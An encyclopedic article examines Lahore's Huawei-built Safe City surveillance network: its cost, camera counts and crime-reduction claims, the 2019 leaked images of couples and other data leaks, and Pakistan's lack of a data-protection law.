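# Surveillance and privacy criticism of Lahore's Huawei-built Safe City system

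## How Lahore's police cameras work and whether they make the city safer

The Lahore Safe City is a police surveillance network in the capital of Pakistan's Punjab province. It connects about 8,000 street cameras, the police emergency line and several police databases to one control centre. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei built it between 2016 and 2018 for the Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA), the provincial body that runs it, and the province has since extended the model to every district. "Safe City" is Huawei's name for such systems, and Pakistani governments adopted it. Officials say the cameras have reduced crime and made policing faster. Pakistani digital rights groups, journalists and researchers object that police use the network to watch everyone, with little evidence that it helps, and that private images have leaked from it. They also object that no general law protects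 the people it records, and that it depends on a foreign supplier that may have had access to its data.

### Origins, size and cost

Pakistan's first Safe City was in Islamabad. The federal government conceived it after the 2008 bombing of the city's Marriott Hotel, and Huawei and the national identity-card agency completed it in 2016 for $125 million, according to *The Promise and Peril of "Safe City" Initiatives in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2021), an analysis for the news site Digital Rights Monitor. Lahore's scheme also followed a series of terrorist bombings, according to a BBC report republished by Citi Newsroom. The Punjab government created the PSCA by ordinance in 2015, and the provincial assembly followed with an act in 2016. That November, the assembly's opposition leader, Mian Mehmood-ur-Rasheed, complained to the newspaper The News that the government had launched the scheme in haste,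 without a debate in the assembly or in public (*A Safe project?*, 2016).

Huawei was the only bidder. In *10,000 surveillance cameras to be installed in Lahore* (Usman, 2016), an official said that the rules forbade negotiating with a single bidder but that the company had "voluntarily" cut its price from Rs16 billion to Rs12 billion. The chief minister, Shahbaz Sharif, gave a different account at the inauguration, saying he had talked the lowest bidder down himself (Dawn, *Punjab Safe City Project inaugurated*). The PSCA's chief operating officer, Akbar Nasir Khan, signed the contract with Huawei in May 2016. According to Dawn's *Safe City deal inked* (2016), the contract's stated targets were terrorism, sabotage and organised crime.

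Published camera counts differ mostly because some describe plans. The 10,000 in Usman's headline was the number planned in April 2016. The contract a month later provided for 8,023 street cameras and 800 vehicles with their own cameras. The British engineering firm Arup, the PSCA's technical adviser, says in *The Lahore Safe City project* that 8,000 were installed. The older figure of 10,000 still appears in academic work.

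Published costs for the system vary, and most of the variation probably comes from counting different things. Huawei's price was Rs12 billion, including operation and maintenance, which Ahmed converts to about $100 million. *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi* (Feroze, 2024) cites an interview with a PSCA official who gave $150 million as the cost of the whole project at its launch. In 2021, The Express Tribune's *Advanced surveillance keeps crime at bay in Lahore* cited a PSCA spokesperson's figure of Rs17.5 billion for the 8,000 cameras. Feroze puts running costs at another Rs3.67 billion a year.

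### From the street to the case file

Street cameras send footage over roughly 2,000 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre to the Punjab Police Integrated Command, Control and Communication Centre (PPIC3), which opened in January 2018. A private 4G network carries video from officers' handsets. When the journalist Ahsan Malik visited for *Living under smart surveillance* (2022), about 600 officials were working on the system. Malik describes an operator with three screens in front of her and a wall of live video to her left. Representatives of other bodies, including the military intelligence agencies ISI and MI, sat together on the same floor.

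Operators alert the local police when they see something suspicious, and some matching is automatic. Feroze reports that in 2024 the system included 1,200 cameras that read number plates and 600 that recognise faces, with face recognition linked to the police's criminal record database. Staff also use face recognition to find missing people. They circulate a photograph, the software alerts the centre if a camera has caught that face, and the nearest police station sends someone. The centre also receives calls to the emergency number, 15, and a dispatch room directs patrols to the caller.

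Getting footage into a criminal case is slower. The investigating officer has to come to the PSCA in person, hand in their mobile phone at reception and submit a copy of the first information report, the document Pakistani police use to register a crime. A PSCA officer then searches the recordings and hands over any relevant footage on a CD. The PSCA told Feroze that the procedure protects the chain of custody.

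The network now extends well beyond Lahore. By June 2026 it had 17,000 cameras in 43 cities, with another 10,000 planned for smaller towns and private cameras joining the system, according to CW Pakistan's *Punjab Safe Cities Completes 17000 Camera Network Across All Districts* (2026). In August Chief Minister Maryam Nawaz inaugurated the integrated network across all 41 districts, and the PSCA's managing director described cameras that could identify faces and detect weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026). The newer cities run on software from the province's own Information Technology Board, Feroze notes, so "Huawei-built" describes Lahore better than the whole network. In September police finished training with body-worn cameras, starting in Lahore. These cameras recognise faces, so patrolling officers can use face recognition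 on streets that have no fixed camera. They also read number plates, and district control rooms can watch them live, according to The Express Tribune's *Lahore police to begin using body-worn cameras after training* (2026).

### The demand for proof

The critics' first argument is about proportionality, the principle that an intrusion on a right should be no greater than its proven public benefit warrants. Street cameras record everyone who passes, and almost none of those people are suspected of anything. Under this argument, the state must therefore show that crime fell and that the cameras caused the fall. The lawyer Waqqas Mir made an early version of the case to The News in 2016, warning that people who knew they were being watched might speak less freely and that nobody knew how long the PSCA would keep its records. A senior police officer, Syed Karrar Hussain, replied that cameras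 did not encroach on privacy and only protected the city. The PSCA had set itself a goal of reducing crime by 20 to 30 per cent within five years.

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), founded by the lawyer Nighat Dad, published the first full critique, *Punjab Government's Safe Cities Project*, in August 2018. DRF asked whether the government's idea of a safe city matched that of its residents. Women activists in its focus groups wanted streets and transport where they did not feel out of place. Lawyers and digital rights activists wanted fewer arbitrary roadblocks and less policing. DRF concluded that the PSCA had digitised the old way of policing without changing it, and that it operated with very little accountability or transparency. DRF credited the cameras with securing large events and holidays, but found that the benefit had not "trickled down" to everyday crime or the harassment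 of women in public.

Akbar Nasir Khan called the report "baseless" and reserved the right to sue, according to the newspaper Business Recorder. He objected that DRF had no research agreement with the PSCA and had relied on secondary sources and media reports. DRF had itself acknowledged relying on those sources. It had held some preliminary meetings with the PSCA on the record, but the authority then delayed and finally refused further interviews. Khan's complaint about method therefore carries little weight, because the PSCA itself withheld the primary evidence. A better objection is that DRF published seven months after the control centre opened, too early to measure a lasting effect on crime, and that its focus groups could show what people wanted from a safe city but not whether robberies had gone down.

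Khan's evidence for the system was that police response times in Lahore had improved by 12 to 15 minutes. Business Recorder reported no starting figure, sample or method. According to Feroze, the project aimed to cut response times from 20 minutes to between 7 and 9, a reduction of 11 to 13 minutes, so Khan was claiming that the system had met or beaten its target within months. That may be true, but faster responses come mainly from taking emergency calls centrally and tracking patrol cars. Neither requires filming the public, so even a well-documented reduction would justify the dispatch room more than the cameras.

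A quick police arrival also does little to resolve the victim's case. J-PAL's *Safe Cities*, which outlines a randomised trial that economists are running with the PSCA, cites surveys in which only 7 per cent of urban residents who reported a crime through the 15 line had it formally resolved. The trial tests a complaints hotline and legal advice, not the cameras.

In 2021, Ahmed looked for data on outcomes and found little. According to government figures, rapes, abductions, murders, burglaries and car snatchings had fallen, while other serious and violent crimes had risen. The traffic figures were weaker evidence. In 2020 the PSCA issued 1.98 million electronic tickets and the government collected Rs192.73 million, or about Rs97 per ticket. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether driving improved without knowing how many drivers paid or how many offences the cameras missed.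 Ahmed also objected that the project treated danger as something strangers do on the street, which leaves out domestic violence.

### What the crime figures can bear

At least two studies have tried to measure the effect on crime, but only one isolates the cameras. Tariq et al. describe theirs as the first evaluation of its kind in Pakistan. They analysed calls to the 15 line using an interrupted time series analysis, which compares the trend before a change with what happens after it. They found a statistically significant fall in street crime in the short run but no reduction in the long run. They suggest the lack of a long-run reduction may be due to poor implementation or to the cameras covering only a few major roads.

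Feroze, a civil servant, compared police-registered street crime in Lahore with that in Karachi, which had some cameras but no full Safe City system.

| Year | Lahore, street crimes | Share with PSCA evidence | Karachi, street crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,768 | – | 17,399 |
| 2018 | 3,577 | 12.7% | 17,421 |
| 2019 | 4,220 | 13.6% | 21,258 |
| 2020 | 4,038 | 13.8% | 23,804 |
| 2021 | 14,751 | 6.0% | 29,173 |
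| 2022 | 23,762 | 8.8% | 33,503 |
| 2023 | 35,573 | 7.3% | 35,689 |

Registered street crime in Lahore rose about tenfold between 2018 and 2023, while Karachi's doubled. Lahore's figure more than tripled in 2021 alone, and it is hard to believe that actual street crime rose that much in a year. Feroze gives the likely explanation, which is that superiors judge police by their crime statistics, so officers often decline to register reported crimes. A change in that habit would produce this sort of jump. The figures are therefore not proof that the cameras failed, though they do show that registered crime did not meet the PSCA's target. Tariq et al. use a better measure, calls to the helpline, which are recorded whether or not an officer later registers the case.

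The evidence figures are less exposed to this problem. The number of robbery and snatching cases in which the PSCA supplied footage grew from 455 in 2018 to 2,596 in 2023. This is a real contribution, but the share of cases with such footage never reached 14 per cent. When Feroze asked 100 investigating officers why they did not use the service more, 42 per cent cited workload, 28 per cent cited the PSCA's cumbersome procedures and 13 per cent cited cameras that did not work. Investigators in Lahore had an average of 171 cases each a year. The limited use of footage matters for proportionality because the cameras film everyone, whether or not a detective has time to collect the recording.

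Individual cases show benefits. Malik describes a 2018 case in which police arrested six people after a dead man's relatives accused their rivals of murder. Footage showed the man climbing a fence and jumping, and the six went free. The PSCA also told Malik that it had traced more than 400 missing people and over 7,000 lost or stolen vehicles. Police said crime had risen on Lahore's outskirts but not where there were cameras. If true, this would count in the project's favour, unless offenders had moved to streets without cameras. Malik's article gives no figures to check this.

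The UK's College of Policing, summarising reviews of camera schemes, concludes that they have reduced crime overall, with some evidence of increases. This gives some reason to expect an effect in Lahore, but it doesn't show whether the city's own scheme has reduced crime.

Officials now claim far larger gains. In March 2026 the PSCA credited its cameras and AI with a fall of about 74 per cent in Lahore's crime, the state news agency reported in *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc*. In August, while inaugurating the provincial network, officials estimated the fall at 80 per cent. Both times they also credited the police and the Crime Control Department, a force that Punjab set up in April 2025. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan investigated that department's conduct in *The CCD’s role in Punjab* (2026) and put the number of suspects killed at 924. Killings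 on this scale are an obvious alternative explanation for a fall in crime.

The department can't explain the whole drop, though, because more than half of it came before the department existed. A police report that Dawn covered in July 2025 counted 1,775 serious crimes in Lahore that June, 75 per cent below June 2023 and 53 per cent below June 2024. Those percentages imply roughly 7,100 in June 2023 and 3,800 a year later. The cameras may have contributed to the earlier drop. In July 2023 the contractor had until 14 August to switch on 2,000 more cameras and face recognition, according to CW Pakistan (2023). But the PSCA told Feroze that only 5,259 of Lahore's 8,000 cameras were working in June 2024. PSCA figures in Punjab Police's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority 2024 Report* also show that calls about property crime fell by only 13 per cent in 2024. The crime counts and call figures may cover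 different offences and areas, but the gap between them suggests that part of the improvement may reflect a change in what police register.

No independent study appears to have tested the 74 or 80 per cent figures. The PSCA keeps publishing successes, such as the arrest of a bank robbery suspect within three hours in October 2026. In *Safe City Credits AI For Bank Robbery Arrest Within Three Hours*, Dogar (2026) objected that such publicity "shows the numerator only", because it leaves out the robberies that stayed unsolved despite the cameras and the rate at which face recognition picks out the wrong person.

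### A survey of what people want

Supporters can also defend the cameras by showing that the public accepts less privacy in exchange for security. In *The trade-off between security and privacy*, Apostolakis, Badunenko and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Multan and Rawalpindi, two Punjabi cities then in line for systems like Lahore's. They collected 1,000 responses and used 915. Interviewers used a convenience sample, choosing whoever was available, and 74 per cent of those in Multan were men. Respondents strongly preferred security to privacy.

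The result depends heavily on how the security and privacy scores are calculated. Six of the questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 4, are used to calculate them. The security score is a weighted average of the answers, and the privacy score is a weighted average of 5 minus each answer. Three questions, on crime prevention, help after a crime and the expected fall in crime, count only towards security. The other three count towards both scores: the number of cameras (50 per cent security, 50 per cent privacy), the type of camera (30 and 70) and daily exposure to cameras (20 and 80).

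The scoring method therefore creates a trade-off between security and privacy, whether or not respondents see one. Someone who answers 4 throughout gets 4 for security and 1 for privacy, and someone who answers 1 throughout gets the reverse. Anyone with the maximum security score must have the minimum privacy score. A respondent with the maximum privacy score can get at most 3.25 for security, however much they want crime to fall.

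Suppose the six answers vary equally and correlate with one another at just 0.3, as they might if some people tend to tick high boxes and others low ones. By a rough calculation, the weights would then produce a correlation of about −0.72 between security and privacy. The paper's regressions imply similar correlations, about −0.71 in Multan and −0.74 in Rawalpindi. The comparison is loose, because the paper uses logarithms and gives extra weight to the questions each respondent ranked as most important. Even so, a negative relationship this strong could reflect a real trade-off, a habit of ticking high or low boxes, or a general liking for cameras.

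Police officers who knew the Lahore project set the weights in a focus group. Apostolakis and colleagues defend this by arguing that officers have practical knowledge the public lacks, and they report that results were stable under other weights. Changing the weights does not help much if both scores are still calculated from the same answers.

The paper is also inconsistent about what its key number means. A preference parameter below 1 means that a person values security more in the theoretical model, but privacy more in the section on estimation. The estimates are 0.56 for Multan and 0.58 for Rawalpindi, so they support the paper's headline that people value security more only under the first definition, and the opposite conclusion under the second. In its employment results, the paper even describes similar coefficients as "skewed towards privacy".

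Even a sound survey of this kind would measure only what people hope cameras will do, not whether they do it. The journal also received the paper in April 2024, before Rawalpindi had the nearly 1,700 working cameras that Dawn described in *Boosting public safety through high quality surveillance cameras* (2025).

The fourth author is Akbar Nasir Khan, who signed the Huawei contract for the PSCA and dismissed DRF's report. The paper identifies him as Islamabad's police chief. When he took that post in May 2022, Dawn listed the establishment of the PSCA among his earlier work, and it later reported that he had left the post by March 2024. The paper credits him with contributing to the investigation, the data and the analysis, and its authors declare no competing interests.

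## The 2019 images of couples and other leaks

None of the six survey answers behind those scores concerned what happens to recordings once the police have them. In January 2019, pictures of couples in cars, some in intimate moments, spread on social media in Pakistan. Many people concluded that someone with access to a Safe City system had released them.

That would be an insider leak, in which someone with authorised access to material passes it to people who have no right to it. An outside hacker has to break in first, as happened at Islamabad's Safe City in May 2024, when someone got into its main server and a server holding criminal records. Officers told Dawn that staff had used simple, common passwords, and that the cameras ran on separate lines that nobody could penetrate without an official's login. Footage can also leak from a private camera, such as a cinema's, without the police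 ever having held it. Better passwords and firewalls help keep hackers out but do little to stop leaks by people with authorised access.

### Tracing the January images

In August 2018, five months before the pictures began to spread, the PSCA's chief operating officer, Akbar Nasir Khan, told visiting researchers that the authority's data was "absolutely secure", according to UrduPoint's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority A National Security Project* (2018). He said nobody could obtain any of it without following set procedures.

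On 20 January a Twitter user, Hasan Zaidi, posted some of the images with faces and number plates blocked out, saying they allegedly came from Safe City cameras in either Islamabad or Lahore. Islamabad's deputy commissioner replied the same day that he had "double checked the code" and the area was not Islamabad. He added that the source might be a private camera. The PSCA also denied that its cameras took the pictures, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Pictures allegedly taken from Safe City cameras stir controversy* (2019).

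Sadaf Khan, a co-founder of the media rights group Media Matters for Democracy (MMfD), did not believe the denials. She told Digital Rights Monitor, which MMfD publishes, that the pictures had a consistent angle from a high mount, which made their origin "pretty obvious". She argued that either the authorities were misleading the public or someone had hacked their systems without their knowledge. Her argument leaves out private cameras mounted equally high, though a consistent angle does fit a single operator's equipment. The technology news site ProPakistani (2019) asked who else had the authority to install cameras that could film people in vehicles on public roads, and who would hold that operator accountable.

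After an inquiry, the Islamabad police announced on 22 January that the pictures were not from the capital. Investigators had contacted the owners of the vehicles. One, whose car had an Islamabad number plate, said the camera had photographed him in Lahore. Another said he had sold his car to a Lahore resident, according to Dawn's *Leaked Safe City images spark concern among citizens* (2019), although The Express Tribune's *Police deny photos are of Islamabad* (2019) describes the seller himself as living in Lahore. A third, a doctor from Bahawalpur, had visited Lahore from 7 to 12 December 2018, and Dawn dates his picture to the same period.

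The Islamabad police had an interest in clearing their own cameras, but the owners' statements are specific, and two of them place the car in Lahore at the relevant time. This is fairly good evidence that the car was photographed in Lahore, but weaker evidence that a Safe City camera photographed it, because the city has many private cameras.

The nearest thing to an official admission came that December, when Waqaruddin Syed, the deputy inspector general for police operations in Islamabad, said that officials in Lahore had also been dismissed for leaking Safe City images, according to Dawn's *Police leaking footage of citizens, suspects raises questions about fair trial* (2019). The Islamabad inquiry's report had gone to the holder of Syed's post in January, so he may have known more than he said. But he was speaking about another province's staff, and the article gives no date or number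 for the dismissals and does not connect them to the January pictures, so they could have followed a different leak.

Lahore's Safe City network is still the most likely source, but nothing ties a particular picture to a particular PSCA camera. The deputy commissioner's remark suggests that Safe City pictures carry an identifying code. If so, the PSCA could have checked the codes against its own cameras and published the result, but it does not appear to have done so. The Islamabad police do not appear to have published their report either, and the names of the dismissed Lahore officials have not become public.

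The PSCA was still denying any leak in October 2022, when Kamran Khan, by then its chief operating officer, told Malik that none had occurred at the centre. This contradicts Syed, unless Khan meant only the control centre. The PSCA had by that time supplied law-enforcement agencies with 17,000 clips, and a recipient could have leaked one outside the centre.

### Privacy on a public road

Malik Ali Amir, the PSCA's managing director, told a PSCA conference on privacy that the cameras watched only public places and that their angles prevented anyone from monitoring homes or private gatherings, Business Recorder reported. The same reasoning could also be used to claim that a couple on a public road has no privacy to lose, since anyone on the pavement could have seen them. In October 2019, a couple faced a charge of public indecency after being filmed in their car on a highway, though not by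 a Safe City camera. A reader made a similar argument in a comment under The Express Tribune's *Couple charged with 'public indecency' after highway video surfaces*, saying that looking in through clear glass did not invade anyone's privacy.

But a passer-by sees the couple for a second or two, probably doesn't know them and keeps no picture. A recording lets an operator pause it, enlarge the image and pick one car out of a day's traffic. Once the picture circulates, it can reach the couple's relatives and employers. Zaidi hid the number plates in his post, but the police traced the owners, so the plates were presumably readable in other copies.

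The European Court of Human Rights accepted this distinction in *Peck v. United Kingdom* (2003), about a man filmed by street CCTV. Anglia Television and the BBC showed the footage with inadequate masking, and neighbours, colleagues, friends and family recognised him, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Court of Human Rights*. British courts had rejected his complaint. The legal news service Out-Law News reported that the European court held that his exposure "far exceeded any exposure to a passer-by" and that the disclosure disproportionately interfered with his private life.

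The European Convention doesn't bind Pakistan, but Pakistani judges have used a similar idea. In a case about the filming of suspects, Justice Ali Zia Bajwa of the Lahore High Court defined privacy as a person's right to control the spread of information about themselves, Dawn reported. The final ruling stops the media from broadcasting interviews or confessions of accused people in custody, according to a case summary by LEAP Pakistan. Applying this reasoning to people in cars would be a new step. But Bajwa's definition concerns who spreads the information, so being in a public place does not settle whether someone's privacy was violated.

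The public-road argument is therefore a reasonable response to people who object to being filmed by police cameras at all, but it doesn't adequately answer those whose pictures an official has copied and passed on.

### The harm, and the limits of access controls

Most of what is known about the harm comes from Syed. He told Dawn that images leaked from Safe City cameras had led to a couple's divorce, but did not make clear in which city. He also said that police officials in Islamabad had copied videos in 2014–15 and used them to blackmail people, and that the force had dismissed those involved.

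The date is odd because, according to Ahmed, the Islamabad system was finished only in 2016. Either some cameras were working earlier or Syed had the year wrong. Another senior officer, speaking anonymously in January 2019, described a 2016 leak in Islamabad that included photographs of girls and ended with four dismissals. This may be the same case. Neither officer named a victim, but police officers have little reason to invent misconduct by their own force, so their general claim that insiders abused the footage is credible.

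The same anonymous officer insisted that the capital's operating procedure made it impossible to leak images from the control room. Hassam Iqbal, a police superintendent at Islamabad's Safe City, told Dawn that staff worked under logins and passwords, and that a log recorded who used each camera, when, and on which computer. He said that downloading needed a senior officer's approval, that the control room had no internet connection, and that staff could not bring in phones, cameras or USB drives. Anyone who copied footage would be charged under cybercrime law, he said.

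These controls are sensible, and they would stop a bored operator from photographing the screen if someone enforced the phone ban. They do less to stop a person whose job includes obtaining copies. An officer can get approval to download a clip for an investigation and forward it a week later from a phone outside the building. The log would show who opened the file and when, but not what happened to the copy, and it deters people only if somebody reads it. Geo News' *How safe is 'safe city'?* calls for tamper-evident logs, independent audits, and the deletion of raw footage after a set period unless an active case needs it.

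Control also weakens when several bodies share the system. The anonymous officer said that three other authorities used and controlled Islamabad's cameras. In Lahore, Kamran Khan acknowledged that there was "still a long way to go" to stop intelligence officials from interfering in the PSCA's affairs, according to *Life under Big Brother's watch*, Ali's article for the news site Lok Sujag. Khan declined to tell Ali whether the PSCA was doing anything to prevent misuse of its footage.

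### Two cases that belong elsewhere

In September 2019, security footage of couples in at least two Lahore cinemas spread online. It came from the cinemas' own night-vision cameras and had nothing to do with the PSCA, though critics often mention it alongside the January pictures. In a statement included in DESIblitz's *Lahore Cinema shares ‘Indecent Acts’ by Couples from CCTV*, one cinema responded that it recorded customers for their safety and kept the footage for 15 days. It said it would put up signs and never filmed bathrooms or staff changing rooms.

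Social media platforms removed the videos after complaints, but people kept sharing them on WhatsApp. The Federal Investigation Agency's cybercrime wing did not investigate. Its director told Ghani (2019), in *Not investigating CCTV footage leak from Lahore's cinema*, that it acted only when an aggrieved person complained, and none had. That rule is hard on the victims, who would have to identify themselves as the couple in the video.

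Salman Sufi, a policy specialist and women's rights campaigner, and Nighat Dad of DRF started a campaign in response. According to *State of surveillance* (Husain, 2019), they wanted signs wherever cameras operated, footage deleted after 24 hours unless there was a security threat, and managements to take full responsibility for leaks. The distinction between private and police cameras has since become less clear. The PSCA told Malik in 2022 that it had mapped 400,000 cameras on private property and was negotiating with housing societies and commercial buildings to connect their cameras.

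The second case is a sale of citizens' records, which Ali dates to 2019. Ali says the data came from a server of the Punjab Information Technology Board (PITB) "affiliated" to the PSCA and reached buyers through Facebook groups. Citing the technology site TechJuice, Ali says the data covered identity-card and family information, crime records, details of hotel guests and tenants, and mobile phone use.

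The date is almost certainly wrong, because TechJuice's investigation, which covered closely matching categories of data, was already in the news in May 2018. Contemporary coverage doesn't support the connection to the PSCA either. According to ProPakistani (2018), the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues identity cards, had given the PITB access to its servers so that Punjab could link identity numbers to records in health, education, policing and other departments. Authorised users in those departments then allegedly shared their passwords, and people with access sold what they found. One seller offered the call records of any mobile number for Rs100.

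Officials gave conflicting responses. NADRA held the PITB responsible. The PITB's head, Umar Saif, said the board was revoking the access of people who had misused it and had taken action against the staff responsible. Two days after that report, the board's general manager for IT, Burhan Rasool, said there had been "no data breach" and called the reports baseless propaganda, according to Arab News' *Punjab Information Technology Board dismisses report of data leak* (2018). Rasool may have meant that nobody had hacked the systems, which ProPakistani also believed. But *Is PITB clueless about Pakistan's largest data breach?* (Sarmad, 2018) reports that sources inside the PITB admitted knowing that people were selling the records online.

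This was probably a serious insider leak, but of databases rather than camera footage. The PITB supplies the software for the PSCA's newer cities, as Feroze notes, which may be how the two became linked. Ali's word "affiliated" is not enough to make the sale evidence against the Lahore camera system. The case is still relevant to that system because, when officials share passwords, an access log shows the login's owner, who may not be the person who used it.

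### An inquiry without a published result

Sufi took the matter to the Lahore High Court in 2019. He asked the court to declare it unconstitutional to film secretly without an overriding public interest, to put cameras in public places without signs, or to keep footage of public places indefinitely or for unreasonably long, according to The Express Tribune's *Salman Sufi vs the Govt of Pakistan*. He also wanted organisations that hold personal data to identify everyone with access to it, Dawn reported. Sadaf Khan brought a similar petition in the Islamabad High Court, which asked the government to enact a data-protection law, according to Digital Rights Monitor (2019).

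In Sufi's case, the Lahore court gave the federal and provincial governments until 23 December 2019 to reply, and two years later it was still giving them time, Dawn reported. In January 2022 Justice Jawad Hassan expressed serious concern that images from the PSCA's cameras were going viral. He told Sufi's lawyer to give the PSCA's chief operating officer a list of breaches, and told the PSCA to hold a preliminary inquiry and report before the next hearing, on 8 February, according to Dawn (2022).

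The judge spoke as if the PSCA was the source, but the order for an inquiry was not a finding that it was. The arrangement also favoured the authority, because it would investigate itself and examine only incidents that the petitioner could list, although the PSCA held the footage and any access records. Dawn reported that Sufi's lawyer gave examples from internet cafes and cinemas, which suggests that Sufi may have had few incidents involving police cameras to list. No result of the inquiry appears to be public. Eight months after the report was due, Kamran Khan said that no leak had ever occurred.

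Evidence of later leaks is thin. *E-challan and privacy* (Zakir, 2025), a letter to The Express Tribune, mentions a viral video from a traffic-ticket camera showing a couple's private moments. The letter doesn't name the city, so the video can't be counted as a Lahore case.

The material that could leak has since grown. By December 2025 the PSCA had updated its public safety app so that someone who calls 15 can receive a link and stream live video from their phone to the control room. Officials said this would let them verify incidents faster. ProPakistani's *Pakistan's New Safe City Camera Feature is a Privacy Nightmare* (2025) objected that the feature had almost no privacy safeguards. Callers choose whether to open the link, so in that respect it is less intrusive than a street camera. But a phone can film the inside of a home, which Amir's assurance about public places does not cover,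 and an injured or frightened person in the picture may not have consented.

In October 2026 Punjab's chief minister ordered strict enforcement of a ban on smart glasses and hidden cameras, citing harassment and illegal surveillance, according to Dunya News' *CM Punjab orders strict action against use of smart glasses, spy devices* (2026). The order concerns private devices, so it does not protect drivers whose pictures leak from police cameras.

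## Surveillance without a data-protection law

Those drivers would have to rely on the laws that already apply to the PSCA, and critics and officials disagree about whether those laws are adequate. In 2018 DRF found no data-protection laws or policies to match the authority's surveillance powers, The Express Tribune reported. Akbar Nasir Khan replied that the PSCA had a proper mandate from the provincial assembly and a public privacy policy on its website, according to UrduPoint.

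DRF and Khan were arguing about different things. The PSCA has had a founding law since 2015, which created it and gave it powers, and internal rules since 2016, which tell its staff how to handle data. DRF's finding, at least as the newspaper reported it, therefore went too far. But Khan's reply did not address a general data-protection law, which Pakistan still lacks. Such a law would bind the authority from outside, give rights to the people it records and set up a regulator to enforce them.

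### A founding law with no privacy clause

According to its records, the Provincial Assembly of the Punjab passed *The Punjab Safe Cities Authority Bill 2015* on 1 February 2016. The bill followed *The Punjab Safe Cities Authority Ordinance 2015*.

*The Punjab Safe Cities Authority Act 2016*, passed by the Provincial Assembly of the Punjab, lets the PSCA build and run control centres, sign contracts and do whatever else its purposes require. The chief minister chairs the authority. Its managing director must be a senior police officer, who has to keep each centre "at the disposal of the Head of District Police". The government nominates the assembly members and three "eminent persons" who also sit on the authority.

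The act has no clause on privacy, on how long the PSCA may keep footage, or on whether people may see recordings of themselves. It requires "an effective oversight mechanism" but leaves the design to the PSCA. The Auditor General of Pakistan audits the authority's accounts but not its surveillance.

Two other clauses make the PSCA harder to challenge. One gives the act priority over any conflicting law. The other bars suits and prosecutions over anything the authority or its staff do "in good faith" under the act, as *Safe City Authority bill* (Usman, 2016) reported when the assembly passed the bill. An operator who sells a picture is plainly not acting in good faith, so the immunity matters more for a manager whose weak controls made the sale possible, and for the PSCA itself.

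### Rules the authority applies to itself

The PSCA first relied on its Electronic Data Regulations of 2016, which Ahmed says had several gaps. In 2020 it produced Data and Privacy Protection Procedures, with guidelines on using, sharing and handling data, but Ahmed considered these inadequate without a national law behind them. Neither text appears to be readily available online, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether staff comply. The founding act provides for regulations published in the official Gazette but does not mention procedures, so the 2020 document is probably an instruction to staff that the PSCA can change when it likes.

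At the PSCA's privacy conference, its managing director said operators had limited and controlled access to data and that senior police officers supervised them constantly. Ali Akbar Qureshi, a retired judge at the event, called the authority's data-security measures satisfactory, Business Recorder reported. He was responding to a briefing by the PSCA, not reporting on an inspection of its records.

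Punjab's planning department has published more detailed rules, the *Data Processing Protocols 2018*. They apply to provincial departments, subsidiary authorities and autonomous bodies, a description that fits the PSCA, and became compulsory after six months. They limit access to employees who need the data for their work. Staff must use their own accounts, and server rooms should have biometric entry and a record of who enters. Before sharing personal data, an organisation should consider eleven questions, including whether the person would be likely to object, and record the answers.

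The protocols are weaker on retention and oversight. They set no fixed period for keeping data, requiring only that it be reviewed regularly and deleted once its purpose has passed. Police could argue that almost any street recording might still help a future investigation. Senior managers review the entry records, and each organisation audits its own data at least once a year, but independent audits are only "recommended".

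### The constitution and the cybercrime act

Article 14 of Pakistan's constitution makes "the dignity of man and, subject to law, the privacy of home" inviolable. Because the privacy clause refers to the home, it is an awkward basis for objecting to street cameras, although the protection of dignity is not limited to the home and Justice Bajwa's definition of privacy is broader. The clause fits the PSCA's live-video feature of December 2025 much better, since callers may be filming inside a home. The words "subject to law" still allow parliament or the assembly to authorise intrusions.

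The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 punishes people who dishonestly access, copy or transmit data without authorisation. It overlaps only slightly with a data-protection law, although DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan* describes it as serving a similar purpose. The Act could apply to an officer who forwards a clip to friends, but it does not limit how much the PSCA records or require it to delete footage by a certain time. Saifullah Khan (2026) writes in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* that criminal law generally responds after a wrong has been done, whereas a data-protection law makes organisations limit what they collect and keep from the start.

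### Who gets to see the data

The privacy of women who use the PSCA's safety app depends largely on the authority's internal rules. To report harassment or an accident, a woman enters her name, address, location, phone number and identity-card number. Ali reported in 2021 that the authority's privacy policy promised that no citizen, private group or organisation could see this information. Officials in many government agencies nevertheless had unimpeded access. Kamran Khan told Ali that the intelligence agencies and the armed forces could also get it when they needed it. DRF objected that the PSCA had no transparent mechanism for controlling access or protecting the women's information.

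A woman who reports harassment has good reason to give the police her location, but she is unlikely to expect the army to see it. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority's list of services now also includes a Virtual Women Police Station on WhatsApp, so this privacy concern applies to more than one app.

The PSCA did handle the kind of formal requests for camera footage that Akbar Nasir Khan had described. In August 2018 it served requests about five cases of serious crime, according to The Express Tribune's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority helps police beat crimes* (2018). But Malik later found representatives of the ISI and MI on the control-room floor. Someone who can watch the screens may not need to request a clip, and a register of requests would not record what they saw.

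Kamran Khan told Ali that citizens should not see the PSCA's information because it was "sensitive", as it concerned law and order and national security. This is a sound reason to withhold evidence from an open investigation or pictures of other people, but it does not explain why a driver should not see an old recording of her own car or find out who has opened it. Ali contrasts Lahore with London, where the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a right to their own information and a way to hold officials to account.

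Filming political rallies poses a problem even if no footage leaks, because the footage shows who attended and face recognition could identify them. Ahmed argues that constant surveillance threatens freedom of expression. His article documents no case of police using Lahore's footage against protesters, so the danger there is plausible but unproven. The 2018 protocols offer little protection. They class political opinions as sensitive data, which organisations may process only for reasons such as a substantial public interest, but they count crime prevention as such an interest, and police could cite it for almost any rally.

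### Drafts from 2018 to 2026

Pakistan has long been trying to pass a general data-protection law. Bytes for All's *Data Protection in Pakistan* lists an Electronic Data Protection Bill from 2005. The current effort began with a draft in 2018, followed by others in 2020, 2021 and 2023. The 2020 draft, the *Personal Data Protection Act, 2020*, would normally have taken effect a year after promulgation, so even prompt passage would have left a gap.

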